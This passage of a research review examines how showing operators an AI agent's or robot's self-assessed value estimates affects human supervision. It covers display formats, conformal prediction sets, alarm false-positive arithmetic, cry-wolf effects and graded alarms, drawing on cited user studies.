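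The researchers measured reliance by subtracting the person's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total. If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the result is 0.5. People steered significantly more when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better, which is the response a warning should produce. Their trust ratings for the robot didn't rise significantly with real reports, even though the reports changed their behavior.

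People also tended to follow the random labels, so their reliance depended on the label whether or not it was accurate. This isn't surprising, because they had only a few tasks to discover that the labels were useless. The "real" reports may also have been inaccurate for some robots. According to the paper, the simulations used the robot's proper policy, so they would have been too optimistic for robots that moved at random half the time.

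The paper doesn't test whether people did better with real reports than with random ones. That comparison would show whether they benefited from the information in the reports or were only more careful because a report was on the screen.

This is still the best evidence here that an agent's own estimates can help the person supervising it. The evidence applies to whole tasks, because each report appeared before the robot moved. Such a report can help an operator decide whether to let the robot drive, but it can't help them judge whether a particular move is bad.

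### Reports that change during a task

If a robot meets something unexpected during a task, the outcome assessment it reported beforehand becomes outdated. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes software that updates the assessment when this happens. Every second, the software compares the robot's position with the position its simulations predicted, and calculates the probability of a measurement at least that surprising. For example, if the simulations predict 5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the robot is at 6 metres, the probability is about 5%. If the probability falls below a set limit, the software runs ten new simulations from the robot's current position, including any obstacles it has detected, and reports a new assessment.

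The researchers tested the position check on 20 simulated runs in each of three conditions. A low score means the robot's movements were surprising.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| The model includes the rough ground | 0.88 |
| The model doesn't include the rough ground | 0.16 |
| An unexpected wall blocks the path | 0.08 |

The rough ground was the same in the first two conditions, so the check detected a mistake in the model, not just difficult terrain. The check is a useful addition to a value estimate because it can warn the operator even when the last forecast was optimistic.

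In a longer simulation, the robot crossed rough ground and then reached a wall. An assessment recomputed throughout the run was high at the start, fell about 20 seconds in, at the rough ground, and was close to zero about 40 seconds in, at the wall. An operator who saw only the first assessment would have seen high confidence the whole time.

However, each new outcome assessment required simulations and took about 46 seconds, compared with 0.003 seconds for the position check. The robot's goal was to finish within 60 seconds of driving. A higher limit produced more updates and more accurate reports, but used more computing time. Accuracy was measured against an assessment recomputed at every step, not against how often the robot succeeded.

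These results describe the software and don't show whether operators made better decisions. Conlon and colleagues include a small demonstration with a human supervisor. A project page, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, describes a later study in which 21 people worked with a live robot that updated its self-assessment while they did other tasks, but it gives no results.

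### Tests that are still missing

Two papers from 2025 report experiments with confidence scores in the remote control of robots. *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* combines human and AI judgements in a simulated task by taking whichever has the higher confidence. *Is Confidence All You Need?* describes an experiment with 100 people. In both, the AI advises a person operating the robot, so the studies are closer to the experiments on classifier confidence than to a test of an agent's forecast of its own return.

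None of the studies here compared how often people reject bad recommendations with and without seeing the agent's value estimate. None compared a well-calibrated critic with one that overestimates, or tested whether people can learn that low values often come from bad situations. None showed supervisors a language-model agent's forecast of its own success while the agent worked.

Researchers could run the missing experiment in a simulator, which would let them calculate how much worse each recommendation is than the best action. Participants would accept or replace each recommendation from an agent that makes both good and bad ones. One group would see only the recommendations, a second would also see the agent's value estimates, and a third would see estimates taken from unrelated cases. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether any improvement came from the information in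 the estimates or just from having a number on the screen.

The experiment would need to be much larger than the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, which had 24 decisions per display, including those on both good and bad recommendations. If people catch 40% of bad recommendations without value estimates and 50% with them, each group would need to judge about 390 bad recommendations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every decision were independent.

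## The form of the display

An experiment on value estimates could succeed or fail because of how the estimates appear on the screen. Earlier studies used bars, coloured squares and verbal labels. Here are eight ways to show the estimate for treatment A, which has a Q-value of 0.64:

| Format | What the operator sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw return | 0.64 | Means little without the reward scale |
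| Probability | 82% chance of survival | The conversion from return to survival may be wrong |
| Frequency | 82 of 100 such patients survive | Looks like a record of past patients |
| Verbal label | "Good" | Hides differences between cases with the same label |
| Range | 67% to 97% | Easy to confuse with a range of outcomes |
| Set of options | A or B | Doesn't show which is more likely to be right |
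| Trend | 82%, down from 90% | Bad luck can cause a fall too |
| Alarm | Nothing, because the value is above the limit | Most alarms may be false |

### Converting a return

A raw return depends on rewards that developers choose. If they multiply every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same but a return of 0.64 becomes 6.4. An operator who doesn't know the highest and lowest possible returns can't tell whether either number is good.

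If a task can end in only two ways, with a return of H for success and L for failure, the conversion is exact:

probability of success = (value − L)/(H − L)

For treatment A, the formula gives (0.64 + 1)/2, or 82%. The doughnut truck's faster route returns 600 or −1,400, so its value of 400 converts to 1,800/2,000, or 90%. But the truck's other route, which is certain to deliver, is also worth 400, so the formula would give 90% for it too, instead of 100%. The formula fails whenever the return depends on more than whether the task succeeds, such as how long it takes.

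In such cases, a developer can train a separate critic on the named outcome alone, without discounting, as Fatemi and colleagues did for death and recovery. Or the developer can group past cases by value, as in histogram recalibration, and display how often the outcome occurred in each group. Grouping requires past cases in which people followed the agent's policy.

### Numbers, frequencies and labels

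People may dislike probabilities even when they can use them. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), 286 people answered 14 multiple-choice questions with advice from an agent that was wrong on five of them. Seven groups each saw a different kind of explanation, and an eighth saw none. People rated how understandable and useful the explanations were on a questionnaire scored out of 210. The group shown a table of probabilities averaged 145, lower than the 158 from the group shown no explanations. The group shown a sentence giving the share of experts who chose each answer averaged 166, although the sentence conveys much the same information as the table.

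The format did not significantly affect people's accuracy or how often they accepted right or wrong advice. With about 36 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but its results are a reason not to choose a display based on which one people say they like.

Some researchers recommend frequencies, such as "8 out of 10", because many people misread percentages. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) describe the evidence that frequencies work better as inconclusive. Their experiment compared decimal numbers with traffic lights. They asked 104 people to answer ten customer emails, choosing each reply from eight ranked by an AI. For two of the emails, the AI's first choice was wrong and its second was right. In both cases, the display marked the first choice as doubtful.

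| First choice (wrong) | Second choice (right) | Correct with numbers | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 66% | 88% |

Both differences are statistically significant, but in opposite directions. In the first case, the red light may have discouraged people from choosing the right reply. In the second, both replies had yellow lights, so people had to choose for themselves, whereas the wrong reply still had the better number. The effect of a label may therefore depend on where the developer draws the boundaries between colours. However, each person saw only two errors, and people who saw numbers also did better on one email where the AI was right, which Markus and colleagues couldn't explain.

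### Ranges

A range can describe uncertainty about an average or the spread of possible outcomes. Treatment A's range of 67% to 97% describes uncertainty about the chance of survival. A range that covered the outcome for 95% of individual patients would usually have to include both survival and death, so it would be useless to a doctor. Ranges of outcomes are more useful for quantities such as a delivery time.

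*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) considers a range of likely outcomes for each action and a cautious rule that picks the action with the best worst case. A doctor who applied this rule to the ranges for the chance of survival would choose treatment B, because its range starts highest, at 79%.

### Sets of options

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of options that contains the right one at a rate the developer chooses. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard method:

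1. Collect n past cases with known right answers.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. Choose an error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. In a new case, show every option whose score is below the threshold.

With 99 past cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability above 15%. Probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1% then give a set of one option, while 45%, 38%, 12% and 5% give a set of two. A larger set indicates more doubt and shows the operator alternatives. The guarantee holds if the new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

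The guarantee is an average over all cases, so a display can meet it without warning anyone. If 950 of an agent's 1,000 recommendations are right, a display that showed only the recommendation would meet a 95% guarantee. With a 99% guarantee, about 10 sets would lack the right option, so roughly 40 of the 50 bad recommendations would appear next to a better one. But a higher rate requires larger sets. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) points out that at 100% the set contains every option and is useless.

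The size of the sets also depends on what information the model is given. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) tested sets for ten types of decision that scientific agents make. To include the right option 97% of the time, the sets needed an average of 1.5 options when the model was given the current state of the research, and 3.6 when it was given only the question.

Cresswell and colleagues tested conformal sets with people on three tasks: recognising objects in photographs, identifying emotions in online comments and classifying names in sentences. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers and 50 saw conformal sets. The conformal sets contained the right answer about as often as the top three answers did, but they were smaller, with averages between 1.7 and 2.5 options.

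People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with the model's top three answers in all three tasks. For emotions, they were right 59% of the time with conformal sets and 55% with the top three. But the model's top answer alone was right 67% of the time, and the model was also more accurate than its human partners at classifying names. The sets helped most when they contained a single option, so much of the benefit came from showing people when the model's confidence was high. Cases with large sets were also hard for people without help, which limits how useful a large set can be as a warning.

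The experiment didn't include a group that saw one answer with a confidence score. Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared prediction sets with displays of the top prediction and of the top few. Sets were no better, and sometimes worse, for easy images, but they had some advantage for images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small. A more basic difficulty, described in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), is that a set doesn't determine how a person should best use it. Unlike a calibrated probability, a set such as "A or B" can't be used directly to calculate expected benefit.

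Conformal sets also need past cases with known right answers, so a hospital couldn't guarantee that a set contained the best sepsis treatment. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, avoid this requirement by building sets from an agent's own Q-values. Their system rescales the values so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0:

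scaled value = (Q − lowest Q)/(highest Q − lowest Q)

It then shows every action within a margin ε of the best, after adding a small random boost to the others. People must choose from this set. Ignoring the boost, a margin of 0.1 gives these results for the two patients from earlier:

| | Q-values of A, B, C and D | Scaled values | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.64, 0.62, 0.40, 0.10 | 1, 0.96, 0.56, 0 | A or B |
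| Second patient, close to death | −0.70, −0.90, −0.90, −0.90 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | A |

The set gives the doctor a choice for the first patient, whose recommendation is the doubtful one, but not for the second. An alarm for low values would go off for the second patient instead.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the system on 1,600 people, who played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing wildfires. People with the system scored about 30% higher than people alone and over 2% higher than the agent alone. The gain over the agent is small, but most combinations of people and AI do worse than the better of the two would alone. The researchers had to find the best margin by testing many values on players, and a developer would probably have to repeat this for each new task.

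The system doesn't let people reject the agent's judgement altogether, so they can't correct an error if the critic rates the right action far below the others. Rescaling can also mislead people by exaggerating small differences. Four treatments with values of 0.640, 0.639, 0.638 and 0.637 would be practically equal, but their scaled values would be 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

### The alarm arithmetic

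The simplest display is an alarm that goes off only when the value estimate falls below a threshold. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are bad, and the alarm goes off for 40 of the bad ones and 95 of the good ones.

| | Bad | Good | Total | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 | 30% |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 | 1.2% |

The alarm catches 80% of bad recommendations and sounds for 10% of good ones. But 950 of every 1,000 recommendations are good, so 70% of the alarms are false. If the developer improved the agent until only 10 recommendations in 1,000 were bad, the same alarm would sound for 8 bad ones and 99 good ones, and 93% of the alarms would be false.

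This alarm is also much better than most real ones. If the scores of good and bad recommendations are normally distributed with equal spread, this alarm would need an area under the ROC curve of about 0.93. The best area that Kaddour and colleagues found for coding agents' forecasts was 0.64. At that level, an alarm that caught 40 of the 50 bad recommendations would also sound for about 600 good ones.

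An alarm that is usually false can still be useful if operators can check the recommendation. Checking all 135 flagged cases would uncover 40 errors, or one for every 3.4 checks, whereas checking cases at random would uncover one for every 20. An operator who can't check has to accept or override every flagged recommendation. Overriding them all would replace 40 bad recommendations and 95 good ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a bad recommendation does at least 2.4 times as much harm as replacing a good one.

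### How operators respond to false alarms

People who get many false alarms often respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied it in four experiments with 256 people. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, doing sums to order supplies while an alarm warned of faulty containers. The share of true alarms was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants practised with feedback and then learned the exact figures.

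In the first experiment, people couldn't check whether an alarm was true. When at least 70% of alarms were true, most people acted on nearly all of them. When half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 people ignored more than 90% of the alarms. In the group where 30% were true, as in the example above, five of the 11 people ignored nearly all alarms, five acted on about half and one acted on nearly all.

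Ignoring the alarms was reasonable here, because a missed fault did no more harm than a false alarm and people could not tell true alarms from false ones. Acting on half of the alarms was worse, because it amounts to picking them at random. In the example above, that would catch about 20 of the 50 bad recommendations and override about 48 good ones.

In the second experiment, people could check an alarm against perfectly accurate data, which took about eight seconds. In the groups where 10% and 30% of alarms were true, nobody ignored nearly all the alarms any more. These groups checked most alarms and made the right decision after 98% and 95% of all alarms, respectively. The groups with 70% and 90% true alarms did worse, at 82% and 87%, because they acted on more alarms without checking. Checking left less time for the other task. In the groups where at most half of alarms were true, people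 completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

Nearly doubling the time needed for a check reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task had a larger effect. People then ignored most alarms if only 10% were true, but checking was still the most common response when 30% were true.

These results suggest that a value alarm should come with a quick way to check the recommendation, such as running a coding agent's tests. But the participants were students, and their checks always revealed the truth. A doctor who examines a patient after an alarm may still not know whether the recommended treatment is right.

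### Graded alarms

Graded alarms have several levels that depend on how likely a problem is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed them in 1988 as "likelihood alarm displays". In their experiment, graded alarms helped more than a simple alarm when people were busy, but there were only four participants.

The alarm in the example could have a second, stricter threshold. With the same normal distributions, the levels might look like this:

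| Level | Bad | Good | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alarm | 25 | 16 | 61% |
| Amber warning | 15 | 79 | 16% |
| Nothing | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

The display now distinguishes cases that need immediate attention from cases to check if there is time. Later experiments with the simulated chemical plant show that people use this distinction. When they couldn't check, they acted on 99% of red alarms, most of which were true, and on 31% of amber warnings. People with a simple alarm acted on roughly 70% of alarms. The graded alarm led to fewer wrong decisions and left people more time for their other task.

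Adding levels to an alarm doesn't always help. When researchers compared alarms with one, two and three levels, people often treated the three-level alarm as a one-level alarm, ignoring the lowest level and acting on the others. A one-level alarm with a strict threshold worked best. On its own, it missed more faults than the other alarms, but people acted on it every time, so people using it missed the fewest faults overall. The same could happen with a value alarm. If operators act on half of the 135 alarms, they catch about 20 bad recommendations, but if they always act on a red alarm, they catch 25.

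### Confidence in an aircraft-icing aid

Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, and the right response depends on where the ice is. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which described the icing, and nine had a command display, which told the pilot what to do. Accurate information from either display helped. With inaccurate information, pilots did worse than those with no aid, particularly if they had the command display or the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and colleagues concluded that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable. An agent's recommendation also tells the operator what to do, so it may carry the same risk as a command display.

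McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether showing pilots a decision aid's confidence would help. The aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like an aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw its current confidence and how that had changed over time.

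Pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. These results strongly support showing confidence case by case, because the participants were experts and the experiment measured a serious outcome.

The conditions were more favourable than those for many value displays. Pilots could feel within seconds whether their response was working, whereas a doctor may wait days for an outcome. The number also showed the aid's confidence in its own performance, not a forecast of how the flight would go, so a dangerous situation wouldn't automatically have lowered it. The display combined current confidence with a trend, so the experiment doesn't show which helped.

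### Timing and selective display

Operators can see the agent's estimate before or after they form their own view. Making people think first is a form of "cognitive forcing", a group of methods that slow people down so that they consider each recommendation. Markus and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people found it more demanding and less pleasant. Asking for the operator's view first also stops the agent's confidence from influencing the operator's initial judgement, and it gives the developer a measure of the operator's own confidence, which human alignment requires. However, the operator then has to work through every case, including the great majority that the agent gets right.

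A display can also appear only when it is likely to change a decision. Okamura and Yamada proposed in 2020 that a system should show a cue only when a person seems to trust the system too much or too little. In their experiment, people who received such cues adjusted their trust better than people who received none. For value estimates, a simpler rule is to show the number only when it is low. Zhang and colleagues found that people relied more on high-confidence advice. Hiding high values would avoid some of that extra reliance, which matters if the agent can be confident but wrong.

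But operators also learn from the absence of a warning. In the chemical plant, when people could check the containers and the absence of an alarm was right 98% of the time, they almost never checked containers without an alarm. When it was right 93% of the time, they checked about 40% of them. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, 98.8% of the 865 unflagged recommendations are good, so operators would probably accept almost all of them, including the 10 bad ones.

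A developer could combine the two ideas by hiding the agent's recommendation in flagged cases until the operator has made a decision. Operators would then have to decide first in 135 cases instead of 1,000. They would also have their own answer to compare with the agent's, which an alarm alone doesn't give them.
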